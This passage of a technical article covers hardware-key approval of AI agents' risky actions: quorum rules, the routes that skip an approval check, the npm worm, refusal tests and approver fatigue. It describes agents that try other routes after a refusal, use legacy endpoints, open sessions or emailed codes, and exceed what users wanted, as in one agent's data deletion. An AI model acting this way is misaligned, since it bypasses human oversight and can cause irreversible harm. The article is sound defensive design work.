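*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that any two of the three trustees can now decrypt the votes together. This conflicts with the original aim of preventing two trustees from colluding, an issue a reader raised in the comments. A 3 of 5 rule would have allowed for two lost keys and still have required three people to collude, but the association would have needed to find two more trustees.

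Losing an approval key is usually less serious. Nobody could decrypt the votes without the missing part, but a service can register a new security key for an approver who has lost one. However, if replacing a key requires approval from everyone on the list, losing one key can make it impossible to approve the replacement.

### Choosing M and N

A quorum of M out of N approvers withstands M − 1 dishonest approvers and N − M missing ones. Raising M protects against misuse and raising N protects against lockout, but a larger N also gives an attacker more people to target.

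The table assumes that each approver is unavailable 5% of the time and misses 30% of bad requests, all independently. The last column shows what happens if the service sends each request to everyone on the list and ignores refusals as long as M people approve.

| Rule | Dishonest approvers withstood | Missing approvers withstood | Chance of lockout | Bad requests that pass if everyone is asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
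| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 14% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 | Under 0.01% | 47% |

With a 2-of-5 rule, more bad requests pass than with a single approver, because an agent needs to find only two people out of five who miss the problem. Letting any refusal end the request fixes this. The service asks two people, turns to a third only if one of them doesn't answer, and stops if anyone says no. Both 2 of 3 and 2 of 5 then let through 9% of bad requests, the same as 2 of 2, and the extra approvers only reduce the chance of lockout. If the agent submits the request again, the service should tell the next approvers who refused it before and why.

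For most companies, requiring 2 of 3 approvers with this rule is sensible for large payments, deletions of important data and changes of authority. For an irreplaceable key, or for changes to the list of approvers, 3 of 5 is safer if the organisation has five people who understand what they are signing. Requiring everyone, as the IACR did, is hard to justify when losing one key does permanent damage.

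The lockout figures are optimistic, because the same problem often makes several approvers unavailable at once. They may be at the same company event, keep their keys in the same safe or depend on the same login system. A company should keep its approvers' keys in different places and occasionally test whether it can assemble a quorum on a weekend.

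## Closing the other ways to the same action

A physical approval protects an action only if every route to that action requires one. At PocketOS, the agent used a programming interface that lacked the web dashboard's 48-hour delay. Agents are useful partly because they try something else when the first attempt fails, so designers should assume an agent will eventually try every route its credentials allow.

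The routes most often missed are sessions a person has already opened, long-lived tokens, weaker login methods, account recovery, administrators' overrides, and older interfaces that skip the check.

### Where the refusal has to happen

The service that carries out the action has to enforce the check. A program can bypass a check in the agent's own software or on a web page by sending its request straight to the service. Within the service, the check belongs in the code that performs the action rather than in each interface that leads there, so that any interface added later is covered automatically.

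Some systems, including most databases, can't verify a security key's signature. An organisation can put a small approval program in front of the database to verify the signature and then run the deletion. This works only if the database refuses deletions from every other account, including the administrator's everyday account and the backup software's account. Otherwise, an agent that finds the password to one of those accounts can delete the data without anyone's approval.

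The approval program must also refuse requests when something breaks. If it let urgent work through whenever it couldn't reach the list of registered keys, anyone who could cut that connection could bypass the check.

### Sessions that a person has already opened

Ledger's hardware wallets can also serve as FIDO security keys for sites such as GitHub and npm. Ledger's *Security Key* explains that an agent can't start a new session at such a site by itself, but can work inside one the user has already opened. Ledger recommends this as a direct way to keep a person involved without building a separate approval system.

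Letting one touch authorize a whole session is reasonable for routine work but too weak for dangerous actions. If a developer logs in at 09:00 and the session lasts all day, the touch at 09:00 also covers a deletion at 16:30 that nobody had in mind at login. The session also usually depends on a bearer secret, which malware can copy. According to Microsoft, malware that spread through npm in August 2026 looked for the login token held by GitHub's command-line tool.

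Shorter sessions help against a thief who tries to use a session long after login, but an agent needs only seconds to act. It is better to require a new gesture for each dangerous action, even inside an open session. Since December 2025, npm has done both: a login lasts two hours, and publishing during that time still requires two-factor authentication (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). The second factor can be a security key, a passkey or, on some older accounts, a one-time code.

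Some services remember a successful check for a few minutes so that the user doesn't have to repeat it. For actions that need physical approval, the designer should turn this off, because an agent could wait for the user to approve something harmless and act during those minutes.

### Long-lived tokens and the npm worm

The npm worm is the most useful public case, because attackers kept returning while the registry changed its rules. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the first wave on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how attackers took over maintainers' accounts and added malicious scripts to popular packages. The scripts stole several kinds of secrets from people who installed the packages, and the worm used stolen publishing rights to infect more packages. GitHub removed over 500 infected packages.

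A maintainer's security key didn't help if the same laptop held a token that could publish without the key. GitHub therefore started retiring such tokens. In October 2025 it cut the default life of new publishing tokens from 30 days to seven and introduced a maximum of 90 days (GitHub, *Strengthening npm security*, 2025). In December it revoked all "classic" tokens, an older kind with broad access to an account.

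But automated build systems still had to publish, so GitHub let owners create tokens that skip 2FA. In May 2026 attackers compromised the account behind a family of charting packages called @antv. Microsoft (2026) reports that GitHub responded by removing 640 malicious packages and invalidating 61,274 tokens that could publish without 2FA. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security firm Socket's assessment that this provided "breathing room" but didn't fix the underlying weakness, since maintainers would issue new tokens and the worm would steal those too.

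The next large wave came on 4 August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes malware that looked for cloud credentials and for npm, GitHub, Stripe and Slack tokens. Microsoft found that the malware tested whether each npm token could publish without 2FA, an exception that was still valuable to attackers almost a year after the first wave.

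| Date | What GitHub changed at npm | What could still publish with nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens expire within 90 days | Existing tokens, and new ones that skip 2FA |
| December 2025 | Classic tokens stop working and logins last two hours | Newer tokens that skip 2FA, and trusted publishing |
| May 2026 | Existing publishing tokens that skip 2FA stop working | Replacement tokens, and trusted publishing |
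| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip 2FA can no longer publish directly | Trusted publishing, unless the maintainer restricts it |

After such a theft, it is safer to disconnect infected machines before revoking the stolen tokens, and to revoke them from a clean machine. Microsoft found that the August malware sometimes tried to install a program that would do damage if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token.

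### A person's approval before publishing

With trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025, the build system gets a short-lived token for one run of one workflow, and the registry checks it against settings the maintainer registered. There is no permanent token to steal, but anyone who can trigger the workflow can publish.

The August attackers did this by compromising the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library. They added malicious files to its main code and immediately made a release. The build system published the result with valid provenance, a signed record of where a package came from. The record was accurate, but it couldn't show whether the maintainer had wanted the release. Microsoft found that many other malicious versions had no matching change in the public code, which suggests the attackers published those with stolen tokens instead.

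*Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) explains that an automated build can't tap a security key. Staged publishing solves this by having the build system upload the new version to a waiting area, where a maintainer later approves it with 2FA. GitHub released it for general use in May (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026), just over two months before the August wave.

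A maintainer can also limit a trusted workflow to staging. If the workflow tries to publish directly, the registry rejects the request, whatever instructions an agent in the build system has followed. With this restriction, the malicious keyv release would have waited for approval. The maintainer hadn't planned a release, so the approval request would have been a surprise. However, an attacker who also controlled the maintainer's npm login and second factor could have approved the release.

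Staged publishing's main weakness is that it is optional, as GitHub notes. Even after January 2027, a maintainer who uses trusted publishing without the restriction will be able to release a package without human approval. Anyone who wants that protection has to turn it on for each package and check that no other workflow or token can publish the package directly.

The approval may also be weaker than a touch. npm has stopped accepting new registrations for one-time codes, but the August survey still listed them among npm's 2FA methods. An agent can enter such a code if it can open the password manager or app that generates the code. The malware in May tried to break into the password manager 1Password, among other places.

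npm's *Staged publishing* adds that a maintainer can approve up to 100 package versions with a single 2FA challenge, a feature that is still rolling out. This saves time for someone who maintains many related packages, but one bad version is easier to miss in a list of 100. Staging itself needs no 2FA, so a thief with a token can add versions to the queue. A maintainer who finds an unfamiliar version there should reject it and look for a stolen credential.

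Other registries are considering the same approach. Packagist, the main registry for the programming language PHP, plans to require a FIDO confirmation before a release, and developers at PyPI, the Python registry, began discussing a separate staging feature in June.

### Permissions left over from an earlier setup

Removing permanent tokens doesn't remove every old permission. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom told GitHub in June 2026 about a flaw in how npm recognised trusted workflows. Until a workflow first published a package, npm identified the workflow's code repository only by name. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and inherit permission to publish without stealing a credential.

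GitHub's fix, announced in October, makes an unused setting expire after 48 hours. The first successful publication links the setting to the repository's permanent ID, which a stranger can't claim.

An approval service can have the same problem with people. If it identifies approvers by email address and the company reassigns a former employee's address, the new holder may inherit the right to approve payments. The service should use a permanent employee ID and remove approval rights on the day someone leaves. Unused agent permissions should also expire, because an owner is unlikely to remember them.

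### Weaker login methods

Many services that accept security keys also let people log in with a weaker method. Proofpoint's *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* describes a way for an imitation website to steer users from FIDO to a less secure method. The site could then intercept the login without breaking FIDO's cryptography.

Proofpoint had seen no real attacks of this kind and still recommends passkeys. According to SC Media, another security company, Expel, reported a real attack that bypassed FIDO but later retracted the report because the attempt had failed. The evidence therefore shows a weakness in how services combine login methods, but not that attackers commonly exploit it.

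An agent that reads the user's mail can choose to log in with an emailed code, without anyone having to deceive the user. An approver's account should therefore have no login method weaker than a security key. Yubico told SC Media that services should let customers turn off methods that are vulnerable to phishing. A designer should check for that setting before choosing a service, because better keys won't make up for its absence.

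The weaker method may also belong to another company. According to the registry survey, crates.io, the package registry for the programming language Rust, relies entirely on GitHub for logins and doesn't require those GitHub accounts to use 2FA. NuGet, Microsoft's registry, also relies on outside accounts but has required them to use 2FA since 2022. An approval service that accepts logins through another provider should, like NuGet, set its own minimum for them, and should still require a registered key for the approval itself.

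### Account recovery and the help desk

Someone who can reset an approver's login may be able to register a new key and approve anything. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) describes how attackers used compromised npm accounts to change the email address, create a token and publish malicious versions. Since June, npm has blocked publishing and token changes for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code on one of its most important accounts. It also sends a warning to the previous email address.

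In September, npm began applying the hold to every account after a login with a recovery code (GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026)). This matters because an agent might find a recovery code, which is often stored as text in a file or password manager.

The hold ends without any further check. One that begins on Friday evening ends on Monday evening. If the warning goes to a mailbox the agent manages, the agent could delete it. An organisation's own recovery process should send the warning to several people through different channels and keep the account blocked until one of them confirms the change with a registered key.

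A company's help desk can create the same opening if its staff can reset a login after a phone call. Asking for a birthday or employee number doesn't help much, because an agent with access to the staff directory may know both. For approvers, the help desk should be able to suspend a key immediately but not register a new one, since a mistaken suspension only causes a delay, but a mistaken registration lets a stranger approve actions.

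The approver can then use their spare key to register a replacement. If they have lost both keys, they should come in person and show identification to someone who knows them. The service should also require another approver to confirm the new key, because otherwise a dishonest or deceived help-desk worker could register one alone.

### Overrides and older interfaces

An override lets someone skip the approval when it gets in the way. npm's token setting for skipping 2FA was meant for automated publishing. Until this summer, however, anyone with a leaked token of this kind could also take over the account, create new tokens or add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Revoking the original token might therefore have been too late.

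GitHub now requires a person to pass 2FA before changing tokens, maintainers, package access or trusted workflows. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists changes to recovery codes, passwords, email addresses and 2FA settings among the others that would need it. This closes the more serious part of the gap first, because a token that can create more tokens may keep an attacker in the account after the owner revokes it, whereas a token that can publish one bad version does limited damage.

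Administrators often have overrides that people don't recognize as overrides. Railway's Guardrails feature can block certain actions, but Abdelwahab describes it as applying only to members who aren't administrators, so an agent that holds an administrator's token would be exempt. Anyone who can edit the approval rule, replace the approval program or write directly to the database also has an override. The designer should require physical approval for these powers or remove them from everyday accounts.

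Older interfaces are easy to miss because the customers who use them usually haven't changed anything for years. The PocketOS agent used one, which Abdelwahab calls a legacy endpoint. Railway has added the delay to that endpoint and now also delays the deletion of backups.

A service can't always close an old interface immediately. When npm replaced its login system in 2025, the change broke some older versions of Yarn, another tool for installing packages. GitHub temporarily restored the old login route in December, but made it issue the same two-hour sessions as the new one. Those users could keep working, but couldn't use the old route to get longer sessions. A service that has to keep an old interface should apply its new rules there too, and refuse the listed actions if the interface can't carry an approval.

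To find such routes, a designer can search the service's records for every successful deletion or payment in the past year and note which account and interface each used. Some routes won't appear because nobody has used them, so the designer should also ask the provider for a complete list, including command-line tools, mobile apps and support staff's tools.

### Registering, replacing and sealing keys

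Each approver needs at least two registered keys, kept in different places, so that losing one doesn't lead to an exception that allows a weaker method. npm has allowed several keys per account since a public trial in 2022, which GitHub described in *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*. Supplying the keys also removes an excuse for using something weaker. PyPI gave 4,000 hardware keys to maintainers of leading projects before making 2FA compulsory.

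The first registration deserves the most care because every later check depends on it. The approver should come in person, and a colleague should check their identity and watch them register both keys, with attestation, on a clean computer. Adding a key later should require a touch on an existing one, and the service should notify the approver and at least one colleague of the change.

An approver who loses a key should report it immediately, even if they expect to find it. The service then revokes the key and cancels any approval signed with it that hasn't yet been acted on. The approver should register a replacement promptly, or the next loss will require a trip to the office.

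Emergency access is for when the normal approvers or systems aren't available, such as during a fire at the office or an outage of the company's login provider. An organization can register a few keys in advance, seal each in a numbered, tamper-evident bag and keep them in safes at different sites. Their PINs should be stored elsewhere. The service should still require a quorum for emergency use, so that one person with access to a safe can't act alone.

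Emergency keys should have accounts that nobody uses for anything else. Any login or signature from one of these accounts is then unusual enough to set off an alarm, without anyone having to judge whether it looks suspicious. Failed attempts should set off the alarm too, and it should reach several people through a system that neither the agent nor the emergency account can change. If the alarm goes off during a planned test, someone should still have to confirm that the test caused it.

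After each use, the organisation should review what the keys were used to approve, replace the PINs and seal the keys again. It should also test them at least once a year. A key that has sat in a safe for four years may use an algorithm the service no longer accepts, or belong to an employee who has left. When a manufacturer announces a flaw, the organisation needs to replace the sealed keys along with the others.

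### What a reviewer should see refused

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a deployment should ask to see it refuse bad requests, as well as reading its design. The test should begin with a request that works, so that a later refusal can't be due to a broken connection or a mistyped account number. The reviewer then changes one thing at a time. For the €4,900 payment to Halden, with an approval that expires at 14:10, four tests cover the main failures.

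| Problem | What the reviewer sends | What the service has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | The payment without a signature | The signature is missing |
| Expired approval | An unused approval, sent at 14:11 | The time limit has passed |
| Approval for a different action | The signed approval, with another account number in the payment | The payment doesn't match the signed record |
| Unregistered device | A signature from a new key of an approved model | Nobody has registered this key for an approver |

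The test without an approval is the most likely to reveal a forgotten route. At npm, a maintainer who has limited a workflow to staging can run this test by having the workflow try to publish directly, which the registry should reject. The test with an expired approval should use the service's clock, because if the service accepts a time supplied with the request, an agent can make an old approval look current.

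The third test should include small changes as well as obvious ones. A service that compares only the amount will detect a change from €4,900 to €9,400 but miss a changed account number. To test deletions, the reviewer might use an approval to delete one test database to request the deletion of another, equally unimportant one.

For the fourth test, the key should be the same model as the approvers' keys. If the reviewer uses an unapproved model, the service might refuse it for that reason and still accept any key of an approved model. A key that an approver has reported lost also works well, because some services keep an old list of keys in memory after someone revokes a key.

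Each test has to be run on every route to the action. If a service has a dashboard, a programming interface, a command-line tool, an old interface and an administrator's console, the four tests should produce 20 refusals across those five routes. The reviewer should run them with the credentials the agent will actually have, and again from a session that an approver has just opened. Repeating them with the approval program switched off will show whether the service refuses when it can't check for approval.

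An error message isn't enough evidence that a system refused a request, because some systems report an error after carrying out part of it. The reviewer should check the bank balance or the database itself. The tests should also run on the live service, since a test copy may have different settings. They should use targets that will cause no harm if the request goes through, such as an empty database or a one-cent payment between the company's own accounts.

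## Measuring the cost in time and attention

A service can pass every test a reviewer sets and still carry out a harmful action because someone approved it without reading it. How often that happens depends partly on how many requests the approver gets. Each request takes a few seconds of handling the device, keeps the agent waiting, and may make the approver a little less careful with the next one. Researchers have measured handling time for years, but the loss of care is harder to measure and can remove most of the benefit of asking for approval.

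### Handling the device

*Security Keys* (Czeskis and Schilder, 2016) describes how Google replaced one-time codes with security keys for more than 50,000 employees. The keys on sale at the time took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to sign. During the study period, 3% of logins with a code failed, while none with a key did. Calls to the help desk rose slightly during the rollout and then fell, and Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

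These results come from the key's designers and cover logins. Someone logging in already knows what the touch is for, whereas someone approving an agent's action has to read the request first.

Setting up a key used to be harder than touching one. *A Tale of Two Studies* (Reynolds, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined Yubico's keys in a laboratory and then in daily use. Seamons, one of the researchers, notes in *Yubikey Usability Study* that most participants easily registered a key with Google, which guided them through the steps, but fewer than half succeeded with Facebook or Windows 10. Having a colleague watch each registration, as recommended earlier, avoids most of this trouble.

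*DuoLungo* (2026) gives more recent figures for phones. It covers 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, who confirmed their logins with Duo, a two-factor login system, over an academic year. Answering a notification on the phone added nearly 8 seconds to a login on average, and 4.35% of logins failed because the user didn't complete the step. At these rates, handling 20 approvals a day would take less than three minutes. Handling 100 would take about 13 minutes, and the approver would fail to complete about four of them.

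### Lost keys and approvers who can't press the button

In interviews about Yubico's security key, Camp (2018) found that people cared more about keeping access to their accounts than about keeping the contents private, and saw little benefit in the key. According to Indiana University, a second study a year later found the key much easier to use after changes the researchers had suggested, but it was unclear whether people were any more willing to use it.

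Approvers' fear of losing access is reasonable, and is another reason to give each of them a spare key. Google bought about two keys per employee, and some models cost as little as $6 at the time. The device is usually a small part of what a lost key costs. If someone who works from home loses a key and the spare is in an office two hours away, the trip costs far more than the replacement, and their approvals stop until they get there. Approvers should keep the spare somewhere they can reach the same day.

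Czeskis and Schilder consider the effort of a tap minimal and report that visually impaired employees used the keys successfully. An approver who uses a screen reader also needs an approval page that works with it. Someone with limited hand movement may need the key on an extension cable, or a different approved device. The organisation should arrange these at registration. Otherwise the approver may ask a colleague to press the key, and the service will record a gesture that the approver did not make.

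### Waiting for an answer

An approval that takes a person 30 seconds can hold up an agent for hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The median wait between the agent's pull request and the review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The researchers suggest that growing backlogs may explain the change. A company that sends requests to an approver's phone should get faster answers than an open-source project, but its queue can grow in the same way.

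Requiring two approvers makes the wait longer. If each answers within an hour 80% of the time, independently, both do so only 64% of the time. A service that asks a third person when one of the first two doesn't answer also needs a time limit for their reply.

How much a delay matters depends on what has to stop. An agent that can queue a finished release and start another task loses very little, while an agent that needs approval to restart a failed payment system may lose the company money every minute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much waiting for approval matters for programmers. In auto mode, software rather than a person reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among business customers that have adopted it, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more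 productive to begin with.

### How often people say yes

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the company's figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand is bad, a perfect approver accepts 99.9% of requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, which is stronger evidence that they approve requests carelessly, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

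Anthropic also commissioned an experiment, which is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

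Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and people stopped only six of those. Showing an ordinary prompt after auto mode's check would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own company's systems. Even so, they caught only 14% of the bad requests, so a more careful group could catch several times as many and still miss half.

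Yu and colleagues found a slower change over months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

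*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. People may also approve because they are tired or have a deadline. A service that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore skip confirmation for requests the user doesn't trust the agent to handle alone.

### Noticing a wrong detail

Banks had this problem long before coding agents existed. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examined systems that ask customers to confirm each transaction through a separate channel. In one common version, the bank texts the customer the payment details and a code, and the customer is supposed to check the details before typing in the code.

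*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) gives the results. When an attack changed half the digits of the destination account number, 21% of users didn't notice. When it changed only one digit out of eight, 61% of the altered payments went through. In the earlier example of the payment to Halden, malicious software changed four of the eight digits, turning account 7731-2207 into 7731-9915. About one person in five might miss a change of that size even on a screen that correctly shows the altered number.

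A person approving an agent's action often has less information than the bank's customers did, and the problem may lie in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

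Hossain and colleagues showed similar requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were bad.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
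| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The adjusted estimate for the arrangement alone was 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

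People who saw the best screen also refused about 14% of the good requests. At work, where perhaps 999 requests in 1,000 are good, that would mean refusing about 140 good requests for every bad one. Approvers who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer good ones but also catch fewer bad ones, so the study's 76% catch rate is likely too high for a real office.

### Whether a touch makes people more careful

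None of these experiments on attention used a security key. The volunteers and testers answered prompts on a screen, and the bank's customers copied a code, so the numbers may not apply to touching a key.

Requiring a touch could make people more careful, because it interrupts them, they may have to fetch the key, and they have to touch it every time unless the service offers a "don't ask again" option. But the touch could also become automatic, particularly if the approver uses the same key to log in several times a day and has learned to touch it whenever it blinks. Using a separate key for approvals would keep the two habits apart, but it requires buying another device, and these studies didn't test it.

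The findings about details seem more likely to apply to touch requests than the findings about frequency. Requiring a touch doesn't make an account number easier to compare or show where a file came from. But touch requests should be much rarer than Claude Code's prompts, and nobody should need to approve 50 in one sitting.

### How people avoid the requests

People who get too many prompts often find a way to stop them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That is a sensible way to supervise reversible edits, but it would not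 have helped with PocketOS's nine-second deletion.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Some reports involved both problems.

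People can also use hardware to save effort. Most of Google's employees received a tiny key that stays in the computer's USB port, so nobody had to look for it. A key left in the port still protects well against a remote attacker, but not against someone at the desk. If an owner automates the touch, the service can't detect this, because the signature looks the same as one that followed a real press. A fingerprint reader makes both shortcuts harder. A designer who finds approvers using these shortcuts should also ask why the approvers get so many requests.

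### Twenty requests a day, or a hundred

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad and an approver's time costs $60 an hour. Each approval takes 30 seconds, close to the 33 seconds people needed with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Twenty requests a day could each cause a $10,000 loss, and another 80 could each cause a $1,000 loss.

Reviewing only the 20 serious requests takes the approver 10 minutes a day, while reviewing all 100 takes 50 minutes. The table uses the formula from the section on choosing which actions need approval, first with a catch rate of 70% and then with 20%.

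| Requests approved by hand | Catch rate | Expected loss avoided per day | Cost of the approver's time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 serious ones | 70% | $140 | $10 | $130 |
| All 100 | 70% | $196 | $50 | $146 |
| All 100 | 20% | $56 | $50 | $6 |

Asking about all 100 would be worth an extra $16 a day if people stayed equally careful. But if the extra requests lower the catch rate to 20%, almost all of the benefit disappears. Most of that drop comes from the serious requests, where the approver prevents $40 of expected losses a day instead of $140. Over 250 working days, about five of the serious requests would be bad. The approver would miss one or two of them at the higher catch rate and four at the lower one.

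The catch rate doesn't have to fall as far as 20% for the extra requests to be a mistake. Approving all 100 beats approving only the serious ones when

280 × d − 50 > 130,

where d is the catch rate and $280 is the total expected loss per day without any approvals. This requires d to stay above about 64%, so a drop of six or seven percentage points would be enough to make the additional requests counterproductive. With the two minutes per approval assumed in the earlier example, approving all 100 would lose $4 a day even at 70%.

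A real approver's catch rate might not fall by 50 points, and nobody has measured how it changes for physical approvals. But the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, which is proportionally about the same as the fall in the table.

### Asking less often

Asking less often is the only remedy that saves time as well as attention. Narrower permissions, undo periods and signed mandates can all make some requests unnecessary. The service should also limit how many requests one agent can make. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. Each new route may produce another request.

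But people who get fewer approval requests don't necessarily answer them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action separately. Others first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

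The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules let about 60% of excessive actions through, compared with about 40% for people who were asked about every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions in the group with rules went ahead because someone approved them when asked. Writing the rules also took time, so the total time saved was uncertain.

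Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more. The difference between 18 and 11 prompts is also small compared with the sessions of 50 or more in Anthropic's experiment. The safest reading is that designers should reduce requests by removing permissions the agent doesn't need, rather than expect approvers to write good rules or become careful just because they get fewer prompts.

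### Showing the consequence

Better descriptions add a few seconds to each request and, in Hossain and colleagues' study, cut bad approvals by more than half compared with a short prompt. They are worth the time for the 20 serious requests, but even 17 extra seconds each would quickly add up over hundreds of routine ones.

The description the approver sees also has to be right. Hossain and colleagues built software to trace where each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 test moments when an agent was about to break the user's limits. When such software misses a problem, the approver sees a reassuring summary and has even less reason to look further.

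Software should do the comparisons that people do badly. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that customers photograph the payment on the computer screen so that a phone could compare it with the bank's message. The phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. A payment service can avoid the camera by checking the account number against its own records. Warnings about unfamiliar accounts should be rare enough to stand out, so a company that pays new suppliers every day may need to limit them to cases where a known supplier's account number has changed.

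### Testing the approvers

A company can measure its catch rate by occasionally sending approvers a request with a known mistake, much as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. The service records the answer but does not carry out the action. The request should still point at a harmless target, such as one of the company's own accounts, in case the testing system fails.

An approver who handles 20 requests a day, one in a thousand of them bad, would see a bad request on average once every 50 working days. Testing them with one planted bad request a week would add ten over the same period, which might keep them alert as well as measure how many they catch. Ten tests are enough to reveal a collapse in the catch rate, because an approver who catches 70% of bad requests would catch two or fewer out of ten less than 1% of the time. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If an approver catches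 35 out of 50, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so it could still be below the 64% that the worked example requires.

Planted mistakes that are easy to spot, such as an absurdly large payment, will make approvers seem more attentive than they are, so some tests should change a single digit of an account number or describe the correct action on the wrong database. Approvers should know that tests happen but not when. Managers should respond to a poor result mainly by reducing the number of requests or improving the approval screen, because approvers who fear punishment may start refusing everything.

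### Sharing the work

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of the agents' changes, but they didn't test this. In the worked example, five approvers could take 20 requests each. They would still spend a total of 50 minutes a day, but if splitting the work kept everyone's catch rate at 70%, it would prevent $140 more in expected losses per day than one tired approver with a 20% catch rate.

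Each additional approver needs keys, training and enough knowledge to recognise a bad request. Rotating approvers may also help less than calculated. If habits build up over months, as they seemed to on GitHub, a week away from approvals might not reset them. Test requests would show whether a week is enough.

A company can also have software reject bad requests before they reach a person. Anthropic's auto mode did far better than people in the controlled experiment, but an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. With software rejecting the obvious mistakes, the approver will see fewer but harder requests, and 30 seconds may no longer be enough for each.
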